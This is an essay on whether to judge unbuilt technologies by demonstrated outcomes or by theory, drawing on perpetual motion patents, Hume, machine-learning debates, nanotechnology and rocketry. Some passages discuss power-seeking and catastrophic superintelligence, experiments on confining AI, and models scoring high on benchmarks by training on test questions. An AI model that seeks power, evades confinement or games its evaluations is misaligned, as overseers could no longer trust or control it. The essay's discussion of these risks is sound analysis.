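# Outcomes or theory: how to judge claims about technologies that do not yet exist

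## What is being judged, and what counts as an outcome or a theory

People often have to judge machines before anyone has built them. Investors fund them, governments decide whether to regulate them, patent examiners grant or refuse patents on them, and engineers argue over whether they could work. People once judged aeroplanes and nuclear reactors this way, and they are now judging AI systems more capable than any now running. An unprecedented technology is one that nobody has yet observed working. People disagree over whether to judge claims about such a technology by sound arguments made in advance or by results.

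One machine that does not yet exist is a motor that puts out more energy than it takes in. Another is a small probe with a reflective sail, which lasers on the ground would push to a fifth of the speed of light, so that it would pass the nearest star after a little over twenty years. Nobody has seen either of them work, but most people who know some physics would dismiss the motor and call the probe difficult, very expensive and perhaps a long way off. They have no results from either machine, so the difference in their judgments has to come from theory. The motor would break the law of conservation of energy, to which Richard Feynman said there is "no known exception" in his lecture *Conservation of Energy*. The probe is consistent with the known laws of physics. Light exerts pressure, and spacecraft have already sailed on sunlight.

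### Four kinds of claim

Two people can argue about the probe without noticing that they are discussing different claims, one that it could work and the other that it won't fly by 2060.

A possibility claim is a claim that people can build something, without specifying who will build it or when. Before the probe exists, its supporters can calculate whether the design stays within known physical law (Eric Drexler calls this kind of work exploratory engineering). They can also test parts of it, for instance by shining a strong laser at a small piece of sail in a vacuum chamber. One successful flight would prove the claim, but failed flights could not fully refute it, because the next design might do better.

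An impossibility argument is an argument from theory that a technology, or a given design, cannot achieve a stated result. One working example refutes it, and no number of failures proves it, though a long run of failures is some evidence. So anyone who is confident that a technology cannot work is relying on theory. The mathematician Edmund Whittaker called laws of this sort "postulates of impotence" and, as Physics World recounts, thought that all of thermodynamics might follow from a few of them. The same article describes serious physicists who look for loopholes in such laws and end up clarifying the foundations of their field. Loopholes matter because an impossibility argument applies only where its premises hold, so a proof that one design of sail would melt does not rule out other designs.

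Other claims give a number and a date, such as "the probe will reach a fifth of light speed by 2060." Physics limits the speed but has very little bearing on the year, which depends on budgets, laser prices and who runs the space agencies. Before 2060, the useful evidence is mostly indirect, such as how fast laser prices have fallen, how late earlier space projects ran, and how accurate the claimant's previous dates were. Using this evidence requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one. An advantage of the claim is that anyone can check it in 2060.

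The last kind is a claim of safety, such as that the laser array will never damage a passing satellite. Such a claim has to hold under conditions that nobody can list in full. Before the array exists, engineers can work out how it might fail, test its components and read the accident records of similar equipment. Results come in slowly even after construction. If the chance of an accident is the same at every firing, a thousand firings without an accident show only that the chance is below about 1 in 330 per firing, at the usual 95 percent confidence.

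### Outcomes, theories and mixtures of the two

Outcome evidence consists of observed results, such as demonstrations (working examples that others can inspect or repeat), trials under set conditions, track records and measured trends. Theory evidence consists of what somebody has derived, whether a consequence of a well-tested law, the behaviour of a model of the mechanism, or a theorem.

People using the outcome-based standard accept or reject a claim about a technology based on observed results, including base rates (how often similar things have happened before). People using the theory-based standard may accept or reject the claim before any demonstration, based on what follows from well-tested laws, models or theorems.

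The philosopher Karl Popper was apprenticed to a cabinetmaker in Vienna from 1922 to 1924. In *Unended Quest*, Popper (1974) recalls that the cabinetmaker had spent years on models of a perpetual motion machine. People say you can't make one, the cabinetmaker remarked, "but once it's been made they'll talk different!" This is an unusually pure statement of the outcome-based standard. The logic is sound, since a working machine would overturn the physical law that rules it out, but the cabinetmaker had no reason to expect one.

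Most evidence combines outcomes and theory. The conservation of energy is a theoretical law, but part of its support comes from past failures. In a 1900 lecture quoted by Today in Science History, the mathematician David Hilbert described how people sought a perpetual motion machine in vain, then asked how the forces of nature must be related if such a machine is impossible, and so arrived at the law. Outcomes also depend on theory. A reading on a power meter is an outcome, but interpreting it requires the electrical theory that turns a voltage across a resistor into watts. A falling line on a chart of laser prices is outcome evidence only up to the last data point. Anyone who extends it to 2060 is adding a theory, usually without stating it.

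### How much a demonstration should change

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to put both kinds of evidence into one sum. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The Bayes factor is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

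A medical example in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) shows why the starting odds matter so much. About 1 person in 15,000 has Marfan's syndrome, a genetic disease of connective tissue. The main eye symptoms appear in 70 percent of people who have the disease and in 7 percent of people who don't, so the Bayes factor is 10. The symptoms are good evidence, but a patient who has them still has odds of only about 1 to 1,500 of having the disease, and so almost certainly does not have it.

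Suppose that a demonstration of some device is 1,000 times likelier if the device works than if it doesn't. Theory supplies the starting odds that the device works, and the outcome, here the demonstration, multiplies them by 1,000. For the energy-creating motor, a physicist might start at odds of 1 to 1,000,000, which many would consider generous. The demonstration raises them to 1 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.1 percent. For a new kind of battery that no law forbids, the same physicist might start at 1 to 4. The demonstration raises those odds to 250 to 1, a probability of more than 99 percent. The physicist can therefore consistently believe that the battery works and the motor doesn't, even though the two demonstrations are equally strong evidence.

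The result is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it, and the figure of 1,000 deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. If a bad meter or a hidden wire makes one in ten demonstrations of a worthless motor look like a success, the Bayes factor cannot be higher than 10, however impressive the demonstration.

Repetition helps because the factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply. A second independent demonstration with a factor of 1,000 would bring the motor to even odds, and a third would bring it to 1,000 to 1 in favor. Enough evidence can therefore convince someone who starts with low odds, but not someone who starts at exactly zero. Independence is a strong condition, though, and the same inventor repeating the same demonstration with the same meter would add almost nothing.

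### When the patent office wants to see the machine

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has long used something like this rule. *608 Disclosure*, a section of its manual for examiners, says that they do not ordinarily need a model to show that a device works, "with the exception of cases involving perpetual motion". If an examiner doubts that some other device works, the applicant must prove that it does but may choose how. The USPTO's *2107 Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement* requires examiners to accept an applicant's factual statements about an invention's usefulness as true, unless they have evidence that would give a skilled person a legitimate reason for doubt.

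The patent office was once stricter. Inventors had to submit a physical model with their applications between 1790 and 1880, according to *Invention and the Patent Model*, from the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History. A popular history in American Heritage says the office then dropped the requirement for everything except flying machines, and kept it for those until after the Wright brothers flew in 1903. If that is right, the office once held flying machines to much the same standard of proof as perpetual motion machines, and stopped because flight had been demonstrated.

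The inventor Joseph Newman tested the perpetual motion rule for most of the 1980s. In 1980 he applied for a patent on an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". The patent office's Board of Appeals rejected the application because such a machine would violate the laws of thermodynamics. Newman had run a model for the Board, but *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, notes that the Board did not refer to it. Newman sued, and the trial court asked a special master, an outside expert, to report on the case. The special master agreed that the machine seemed contrary to accepted science, but he found the evidence that it worked "overwhelming" and thought Newman should have his patent if he met the other legal requirements.

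The trial court ordered Newman to hand over a device for testing rather than rely on the master's word. *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device* (Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse, 1986) describes the tests at the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. The machine was a large coil of wire around a rotating magnet, powered by a pack of 116 nine-volt batteries. Its current came in sharp spikes, which many kinds of instrument do not measure correctly, so the team measured both input and output in at least two ways. Input exceeded output in every condition they tried. The efficiency was between 27 and 77 percent, and Newman's claim required more than 100 percent.

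The report on the spikes partly explains how honest people could have believed in the machine. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Newman v. Quigg* (1988) describes three witnesses, a physicist and two engineers, who all began as sceptics but changed their minds after watching the device run. They had seen apparently dead batteries revive. Their accounts were mostly anecdotes, with few measurements. It is hard to say how often a machine that creates no energy would give the same impression, but it is probably much more often than one time in a thousand.

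Newman's side objected that the bureau had filtered out the spikes, which his physicist thought were the most important part of the output, and had not measured battery life. The judge gave this little weight, since Newman had refused to say where the output should be measured and had not protested when he saw the test plan. The bureau had also checked the filter and found that it lowered the measured input by about three percent, which made the machine look slightly better than it was. Newman lost in 1988 and lost his appeal the next year. In his foreword to the test report, the bureau's director also appealed to theory, writing that he could think of no way to build this "or any other device" that would violate the conservation of energy.

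Experts should not simply trust their theories and ignore inventors, as the U.S. Supreme Court case *US v. Adams* (1966) illustrates. During the Second World War, an inventor named Adams showed the US Army a battery that could operate from 65 degrees below zero Fahrenheit to 200 above. Army scientists watched it, ran their own tests and did not believe it was workable. Almost a year after Adams's first approach, an expert at the National Bureau of Standards still found his data "far from convincing". But the battery did work, and the Court upheld the patent. Adams's claims broke no law of physics, but the experts thought they were unusually large. They seem to have treated a 1-to-4 claim a little as if it were a 1-to-1,000,000 one, although their own disappointing tests must have played a part.

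There are three main positions on how to judge such claims. The special master holds that observed results should decide, even against accepted theory. The Board holds that sound theory can decide before anyone runs a test. Others want both, first a calculation to show that the thing could work and then a test to show that it does. The three sides disagree about how far past results apply to a new kind of machine, how well tested a theory must be before anyone relies on it alone, and how much a test reveals about what a machine can do. The hardest disagreement is over machines that could cause a disaster when tested.

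## The case for judging by outcomes

The argument for the outcome-based standard comes mostly from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. His *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748) begins by separating two kinds of knowledge. People can work out by thought alone that three times five is half of thirty, but they cannot learn facts about the world that way, because the opposite of any fact is conceivable. Someone who says that the sun won't rise tomorrow is almost certainly wrong but has not contradicted himself. Hume concluded that people learn what one thing will do to another only by experience, when they repeatedly see the same effect follow the same cause.

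In one of Hume's examples, Adam has perfect reason but no experience of the world, so he could not tell by looking at water that it would drown him. Hume also thought that nobody could have discovered by reasoning alone that gunpowder explodes. Even the motion of a billiard ball hit by another seems obvious only because everybody has seen such things. Without that experience, a person would have no reason to expect the ball that was hit to roll away rather than stay where it is.

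Engineers calculate what a machine will do before they build it. Hume explained that they use geometry to find the right dimensions for each part, but apply a law of motion that somebody first learned from experience. A physicist who rejects Joseph Newman's motor without testing it is reasoning in the same way, because long experience supports the conservation of energy. Hume's argument therefore leaves a large role for theory, and counts only against reasoning about causes with no tested law behind it.

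Some of his modern readers think much of the argument about AI risk is reasoning of that sort. Whether a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) would cause a catastrophe is a question about cause and effect, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. These readers think people who have argued themselves into a confident forecast should become less confident and pay more attention to experiments on existing systems, but they don't conclude that AI is safe.

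By the same reasoning, though, nobody is entitled to be confident that a superintelligence would be harmless. Hume also wrote that past experience gives certain information only about the objects and the period it covered, and he could find no argument that justified extending it to other objects and later times. He still trusted experience, as he thought any sane person would. But someone who dismisses theories about a new machine and relies on the record of old ones is extending past experience to a new object, which Hume could not justify.

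### Long chains of reasoning

Hume also warned, in *Of Commerce*, that a person making plans in politics, trade or business should never "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning. Critics of elaborate AI forecasts could cite this warning, but Hume limited it to particular plans. He thought reasoning on general subjects could hardly be too subtle as long as it was correct, since sound general principles hold in the general course of things even when they fail in a particular case. He distrusted the kind of reasoning behind a forecast that a certain company will build a dangerous system by 2030. An argument about what most very capable systems would tend to do is closer to the kind he defended, if the principle behind it is sound.

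Simple arithmetic supports the warning. The economist Tyler Cowen has joked that the standard case for AI risk is a nine-part argument built on eight new concepts. Suppose that an argument does need nine steps, that each is 90 percent likely, and that they are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all nine hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × ... × 0.9 = 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

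or about 39 percent. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each of them convincing and may accept an argument that probably fails somewhere. (The conclusion could still be true for some other reason.)

Multiplying the separate chances of each step gives the wrong answer when the steps are correlated. The chance that A and B are both true is the chance of A times the chance of B *given that A is true*, which may be much higher than the chance of B on its own. Suppose a rocket has nine engines of the same new design, and there is a 90 percent chance that the design is sound. All the engines work if it is sound, and none works if it isn't. Each engine then has a 90 percent chance of working, and the chance that all nine work is also 90 percent.

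Hume noticed something similar in *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, a section of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. He thought that belief fades as a chain of argument grows, even if every link is sound. Yet nobody doubts that Julius Caesar existed, although the evidence has passed through an enormous number of copies. He argued that the links are all alike, since each depends on the faithfulness of printers and copyists, so a person who accepts one accepts them all. Hume was explaining why people believe things rather than how likely those things are, but correlated steps have much the same effect on probability.

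Estimates that look modest can also mislead when they are multiplied. Few people like to write down 98 percent for a claim about the future, and 90 percent sounds more careful. But if a conclusion depends on nine steps, giving each step 98 percent makes the conclusion 83 percent likely, while giving each 90 percent makes it 39 percent likely. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy: by splitting an event into enough stages and slightly underrating each, a person can make almost anything look improbable. The opposite mistake is possible when several routes lead to the same conclusion. Three independent routes, each with a 39 percent chance, give a 77 percent chance that at least one holds. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns that a person who lists many routes and slightly overrates each can make almost anything look likely.

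The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimates the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of six conditions, all of which must hold. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, argues that any of several failures would be enough for catastrophe. Counting an argument's steps is therefore of little use until we know how they are connected. Multiplying probabilities weakens an argument most when its steps differ in kind, must all hold, and have never been tested separately.

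### Alchemy and the steam engine

Machine learning researchers mostly judge by outcomes, and in December 2017 they argued in public about whether they had gone too far. At NIPS, the field's main annual conference, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award for a ten-year-old paper he had written with Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley. Rahimi said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy, because researchers had collected tricks that worked well but understood very few of them. He and Recht asked for simple experiments and simple theorems to explain how the tricks worked.

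Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who ran Facebook's AI research at the time, called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that, in the history of technology, working devices have almost always come before the theory explaining them. Theorists, he said, prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He likened complaining that machine learning had no theory yet to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later analysed it.

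The steam engine is LeCun's best example. Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines from the early 1700s, but Carnot, Kelvin and Clausius developed thermodynamics only between the 1820s and the 1860s. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes thermodynamics as arguably the first branch of physics developed to improve an existing technology. The aeroplane also supports him fairly well. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also holds that trial and error came first and prompted much of aerodynamic theory, although the Wright brothers tested small wings in a wind tunnel before they flew.

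The telescope is a more mixed example. Dutch spectacle makers were building telescopes by 1608 without much idea of why they worked, but Johannes Kepler published a theory only three years later and used it to propose a better design, which astronomers adopted.

Whether radio came before its theory depends on which theory one picks. LeCun picked information theory, Claude Shannon's 1948 account of how much information a signal can carry, and radio is older than that. But James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism predicted a range of invisible waves in the 1860s, before anyone had built a radio. LeCun's last example, the computer, has the same weakness, since Alan Turing described a universal computing machine on paper in 1936. In other cases, theory clearly came first. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, an essay that mostly supports LeCun's view, gives the example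 of satellite navigation, which would drift by about seven miles a day without corrections from Einstein's general relativity.

This history supports a weaker claim than LeCun's. People often build useful devices before anyone can fully explain them, so the lack of a theory is poor evidence that a device won't work. But the history doesn't show that an established theory is a poor guide.

LeCun had a stronger example from his own field. Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors, and no theorem guaranteed that this process would settle on a good solution, while other methods did have guarantees. By his account, researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because they lacked this guarantee, despite ample evidence that they worked. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere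 else. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so the mistake was serious. However, it concerned a technology that already worked, not an unprecedented one. People undervalued the results because they also wanted a proof.

*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, agrees with LeCun that in practical work it would be a pity to give up a good algorithm because nobody can analyse it. But it argues that someone who wants to understand the whole area, rather than find one set of keys, does well to start where the light is good and work outwards.

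### What Rahimi and Recht were asking for

In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), published within days of the talk, Recht and Rahimi wrote that by rigour they meant mainly "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". The dispute was therefore not between practice and theory, as LeCun's reply had made it look. Recht and Rahimi objected that empiricism in machine learning had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until something worked. They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments, as physicists do, and to use "because it worked" as a justification only as a last resort.

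Recht and Rahimi give an example of how a real result can mislead. Researchers usually train neural networks with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers in whatever direction reduces the error. They also change the network's design until gradient descent works well on it. If somebody then trains the same network with a faster procedure and gets worse results on new data, gradient descent seems to have some special power. Recht and Rahimi's explanation is that people had selected the networks to suit gradient descent.

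They also corrected the talk. One of its three examples of unstable training was caused by a software bug that rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. Rahimi had also left out a sentence, because of stage fright, saying how well one of the techniques he criticised worked in practice.

The argument continued the next year. *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018), published in *Science*, reported on a follow-up paper in which Rahimi and his collaborators documented examples of the problem and proposed remedies. The remedies Rahimi favoured were again experimental. He wanted researchers to remove the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see what each contributes, and to check whether an improvement in one area hides a loss in another.

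Both sides, then, wanted outcomes to decide, but Rahimi and Recht wanted better ones. The field has largely kept the habit they criticised. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which researchers compare their models, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as machine learning's "iron rule", meaning that a new method earns acceptance largely by beating the best existing score. The attraction is that nobody has to win an argument about theory first. As Hardt (2025) explains in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, researchers may train their models however they like, and the ranking depends only on how the models do on the test. But Hardt warns that over time researchers may build models that exploit quirks of the test, so that the scores give a distorted picture of what the models can do.

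Some people now hold a stronger version of LeCun's view. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), a paper on large language models, argues that practice has to come before theory in complex systems and may always stay ahead of it. Shannon used guesses of the next letter to measure how predictable English is, yet for some seventy years afterwards no theory predicted that a program trained to guess the next piece of text would learn to reason and hold a conversation. On this view, engineers can use science to rule out what won't work, but they can find what will work only through practice. Theory can therefore still show that something is impossible, which is a larger role than Popper's cabinetmaker would have given it.

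"Permanently" may be too strong. Simon and colleagues agree that people still train neural networks with methods found mostly by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday work, but they point to areas where theory has begun to help. Researchers can now tune certain settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one, and they use scaling laws (measured relations between a model's size, data, computing power and performance) to decide how to use the computing power they have.

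### Experiments in AI safety

Insisting on results is harder when a claim concerns the safety of systems that nobody has built. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by the AI company Anthropic, presents experiments, mostly the training and testing of AI models, as the company's main source of truth about safety. Anthropic argues that there are too many possible systems, failures and remedies to explore "from the armchair alone", and that people who rely on reasoning may focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. The company still sees a role for theoretical work, and says that good experiments often make better theory possible.

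Anthropic also argues that experiments on small models are not enough, because large models differ from small ones in ways that are hard to predict, and some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. It therefore builds some of the most advanced models itself, and admits that this could speed up the spread of a dangerous technology. The researcher Andy Matuschak, in his notes on the essay, finds it unpersuasive because it never discusses anyone's incentives. He writes that the company, its funders and its staff all stand to gain from moving faster, and that any claim they will resist this needs a good deal of support. His criticism is a reason to care who runs the experiments and who decides when the results are good enough, but it does not refute the case for running them.

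A blunter demand for experiments came from inside the community that worries most about AI risk. Mark Friedenbach ran a reading group on Yudkowsky's essays, many of which first appeared on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015), he accused the community of preferring thought experiments to real ones. One example was the argument that people could no more predict a superintelligence than a chimpanzee could predict a human. He objected that this is only an analogy, and that an analogy does not show when it stops applying. Scientists build a model of the thing itself and test it, and they draw no conclusion when their uncertainty is too large.

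Readers replied that experiments are excellent when they are possible, but nobody can compare universes that have an AI safety institute with universes that don't. Mathematicians do better with proofs than with experiments, and an experimenter still needs a way to decide which ideas are worth testing. One reader also used the street light analogy against people who insist on experiments, saying they may study whatever is easy to test and neglect what matters more.

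Friedenbach accepted that a thought experiment can show people that they are confused and prompt a real test. Einstein's did both, but observation proved him right, and Friedenbach thought that nobody should change a belief because of a thought experiment alone. That goes too far, because a person who works through the consequences of his beliefs may find that two of them conflict and have to give one up without observing anything new. Friedenbach's complaint is stronger when a conclusion rests on a thought experiment and nobody ran a real test that was available.

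### Why promoters should have to show results

People who make claims about new technologies often gain from being believed. An inventor wants a patent, a company wants investors, and someone who predicts disaster may want an audience. Nearly all of them can produce a theory. Suppose 95 in 100 promoters with a sound idea can plausibly explain why it will work, and 90 in 100 promoters with a worthless idea can do the same. The Bayes factor for such an explanation is 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06, so hearing it barely changes the odds that the idea is sound. Now suppose an outside laboratory tests the devices, and 80 in 100 of the sound ones pass but only 2 in 100 of the worthless ones do. The Bayes factor for a pass is 80 divided by 2, so passing the test multiplies the odds that the idea is sound by 40.

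The numbers are invented, but they show why an investor might reasonably stop listening to explanations and ask to see the machine. An investor who can't follow the theory has even more reason to do this, because he can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. The alchemists are a fair warning. According to Quanta Magazine's essay, they prepared the way for chemistry but promised far more than they delivered.

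The argument is weaker when a theory is hard to fake, such as a short calculation from known laws that any competent physicist can check, or when a demonstration is easy to fake or to get wrong honestly. Such a demonstration misled the witnesses who watched Newman's batteries revive. A company can also get a high benchmark score by training a model on the benchmark's questions, even if the model lacks the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The large Bayes factor therefore depends on someone other than the promoter choosing and running the test.

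### Before the first success

The main objection to judging by outcomes is that it can't be used to assess an unprecedented technology until somebody succeeds in building it. In 1902 nobody had flown a powered aeroplane, and nobody had built a perpetual motion machine. A person who looked only for working examples had to treat the two alike. Investors and governments have to make decisions in the meantime, and they tend to treat the lack of a verdict as a reason to say no.

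The usual reply is that people can ask for partial demonstrations before the full technology exists. Friedenbach took his model from asteroid defence. When scientists realised that an asteroid might hit the Earth, they listed what they didn't know. They then built telescopes to learn the orbits, collected meteorites and sent probes to learn what the objects were made of, and fired projectiles at high speed to study impacts. A probe had already struck a comet when Friedenbach wrote. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft deliberately hit the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Nobody has yet had to deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth, but the claim that people could do it no longer rests on calculation alone. Friedenbach wanted the same for AI, such as experiments to find out which ways of confining an AI system work.

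Partial demonstrations can also reduce the doubt that accumulates over a long argument. If tests raise the probability of six of the nine steps from 90 to 99 percent, the chance that all nine hold rises from 39 to about 69 percent. If a test fails, the promoter learns cheaply which step needs more work.

Outcomes are less useful for judging claims of safety. Anthropic concedes that the most pessimistic scenarios, in which nobody can make very capable AI safe, might look like the optimistic ones until such AI exists. If so, today's models would pass today's tests in either case, and a pass would be almost no evidence for one scenario over the other (a Bayes factor close to 1).

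Even for a claim that something can be built, somebody has to decide which parts to test and what the results imply for the whole. If an engineer shows that a small piece of reflective sail survives a strong laser, the result applies to the interstellar probe only if a full-sized sail would absorb and shed heat in the same way. Until someone builds the full-sized sail, the engineer has to calculate whether it would.

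## The case for judging by theory

A physicist in 1902 could treat the flying machine and the perpetual motion machine differently, because the conservation of energy forbids only the second. Defenders of the theory-based standard want people to reason the same way about machines that do not exist today.

One of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?* (2007) defended a proposal by the American engineer Eric Drexler for machines the size of large molecules. They would be made of stiff, diamond-like material, with gears, motors and arms that put other molecules exactly where a designer wants them. A nanofactory would be a box full of these machines, building products almost atom by atom. Some people dismissed the idea as pseudoscience because nobody had ever seen a nanofactory.

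Yudkowsky replied that nobody had seen a powered aeroplane before the Wright brothers flew one. "Flying machines crash" fitted every earlier observation, but he calls it a surface generalisation, a verbal summary of past outcomes that doesn't explain them. Someone with a quantitative theory of aerodynamics can explain the crashes and also predict the flight. Lift grows with the square of speed, so if a machine crashes at 20 miles an hour because its wings lift only half its weight, the same wings would lift all of it at about 28. When the theory and the surface generalisation disagree about a new machine, Yudkowsky thinks people should trust the theory.

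He applies the same rule to a computer simulation of a molecular gear. A critic who thinks the atoms would behave differently must either find a fault in the simulation or propose new physics, and can't simply object that nobody has ever seen such a gear.

The argument depends on having a theory that covers the case. The Wrights had little aerodynamic theory to rely on, so their success is a less clear example than Yudkowsky suggests. One reader of the essay raised a similar doubt about nanotechnology. Experimenters often see a quantity improve along a straight line until another effect takes over and the line bends back, so the reader wanted curves established by experiment before extending them to molecular motors.

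### A best guess

Yudkowsky argues that nanofactories are possible, but he calls this "merely a best guess" and writes that it will become a scientific belief only when somebody builds a nanofactory. Nobody has calculated atom by atom how an entire nanofactory would be made and how it would behave. The laws of physics are precise, but the argument from them to a whole factory is qualitative and abstract, and such reasoning sometimes goes wrong even when it starts from the best theories available.

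He thinks of science as a protected pool of beliefs that claims can enter only by passing unusually strict tests. A claim outside the pool can still be the most reasonable thing to believe, given what is already in it. So he sees no contradiction in calling the nanofactory unproven while also calling it irrational to declare on a whim that nanomachines are impossible. An objection based on known physics would not be irrational in this way, and he accepts that Drexler's argument may have a hidden flaw that such an objection would identify.

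This is a large concession. In the aeroplane example, the theory gives the height and speed of the flight. There is no such calculation for the nanofactory, only precise results about some of the parts and a looser judgement that the parts would work together. Two people could accept that deep laws outrank surface generalisations and still disagree about whether the nanofactory is possible, with one giving it a 30 percent chance and the other 90.

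### How exploratory engineering works

Drexler tries to keep the loose part of the reasoning small by choosing his questions carefully. McCray (2015), in *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing*, quotes Drexler's description of exploratory engineering as "designing things that we can't yet build". McCray was writing about solar sails, which Drexler had designed early in his career and engineers had since become able to build. In his later book *Radical Abundance*, Drexler gives three rules for the method, which are reproduced in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*. The rules are to study kinds of systems that current tools can't build, to ask only questions that current science can answer, and to think like an engineer.

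The fuller account is in an appendix to Drexler's *Nanosystems*, a 1992 technical book that calculates how molecular bearings, motors, computers and factories would perform. The first step is to use only established physics. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes the appendix's rules for rejecting designs. They immediately exclude any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or that needs a material stronger than those known or described by accepted physical models. Designers may not rely on the possibility that someone will discover a stronger material later.

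An exploratory engineer may assume better tools in the future but not better science. Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, gives two examples of what this rule excludes: designing wormholes, because the physics behind them is too new, and predicting a breakthrough in long-range weather forecasting, because that would need a scientific theory that nobody had.

The engineer also prefers a design that is easy to analyse to one that might perform better. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler contrasted soft molecular machines that assemble themselves in water, which are fairly simple to make but difficult to design, with hard, dry ones, which are simple to design but which nobody can make yet. *Nanosystems* is mostly about the hard, dry kind.

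Stiffness makes the calculations easier. Heat makes every small object shake, and if an arm behaves like a spring, the typical size of the shaking at its tip is

σ = √(kT / s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature to energy), T is the temperature and s is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would therefore shake by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. A floppy arm would shake much more, and would also bend in ways that a simple formula doesn't capture.

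The engineer then takes pessimistic values for whatever is uncertain. If the stiffness could be anywhere from 5 to 15 newtons per metre, the engineer uses 5. The shaking rises to about 0.03 nanometres, which is less than a fifth of the distance between atoms. Uncertainty about the stiffness therefore doesn't rule out a design that can tolerate that much error.

The next step is to allow wide margins. In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler gives the example of a prediction that may be wrong by 10 percent for reasons nobody understands. A scientist might spend years on the puzzle, but an engineer can add a 50 percent margin of safety and carry on. If a rod has to bear 100 kilograms, the engineer designs it to bear 150, and if its true strength is 10 percent lower, it still bears 135.

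All these rules make the engineer reject some designs that would work. Drexler accepts this because he would rather reject ten workable designs than accept one that fails. The stated aim of the appendix is to find "lower bounds to the performance achievable", that is, to show that some device could do at least this well, though real devices may do much better. A design's failure under these rules therefore does not show that it is impossible, since the rules may be too cautious.

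Drexler did not always keep to this standard. He told Open Philanthropy that *Engines of Creation*, his popular 1986 book, covered a wider range of possibilities with a less conservative standard of proof than *Nanosystems*, and that critics sometimes attack one book for what is in another. How far to trust one of his claims about nanotechnology therefore depends partly on which book it comes from.

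### Reaching orbit on paper

Space rockets are Drexler's favourite precedent. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for how much speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the change in speed, vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's initial mass, m₁ is its mass once the fuel is gone, and ln is the natural logarithm. The equation follows from the conservation of momentum. A rocket that throws out 1 percent of its mass gains about 1 percent of the exhaust speed. Each further kilogram of exhaust pushes a slightly lighter rocket and so adds slightly more speed, and adding up these gains produces the logarithm.

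Getting into a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including an allowance for gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4. Turning the equation round gives

m₀ / m₁ = e^(9.4 / 4.4) ≈ 8.5

so the rocket must start about 8.5 times as heavy as it ends. Of a 100-tonne rocket, 88 tonnes would be fuel and oxygen, leaving 12 tonnes for tanks, engines and cargo.

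That leaves little margin. If the tanks and engines alone weigh 12 percent of the starting mass, which is a pessimistic assumption, there is no room for cargo. But the rocket can be built in two stages, each supplying half the speed, and drop the first when it is empty. After the first burn, 34.4 of the original 100 tonnes remain. Dropping the empty first stage removes 12 tonnes, leaving 22.4. After the second burn, 7.7 tonnes reach orbit, made up of the 2.7-tonne second stage and 5 tonnes of cargo.

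We can tell that orbit is within reach without knowing the exact performance of a future engine. Even with a much worse engine, with an exhaust speed of only 3 kilometres per second, and the same heavy tanks, three stages would still put more than a tonne of cargo into orbit for every 100 tonnes at launch.

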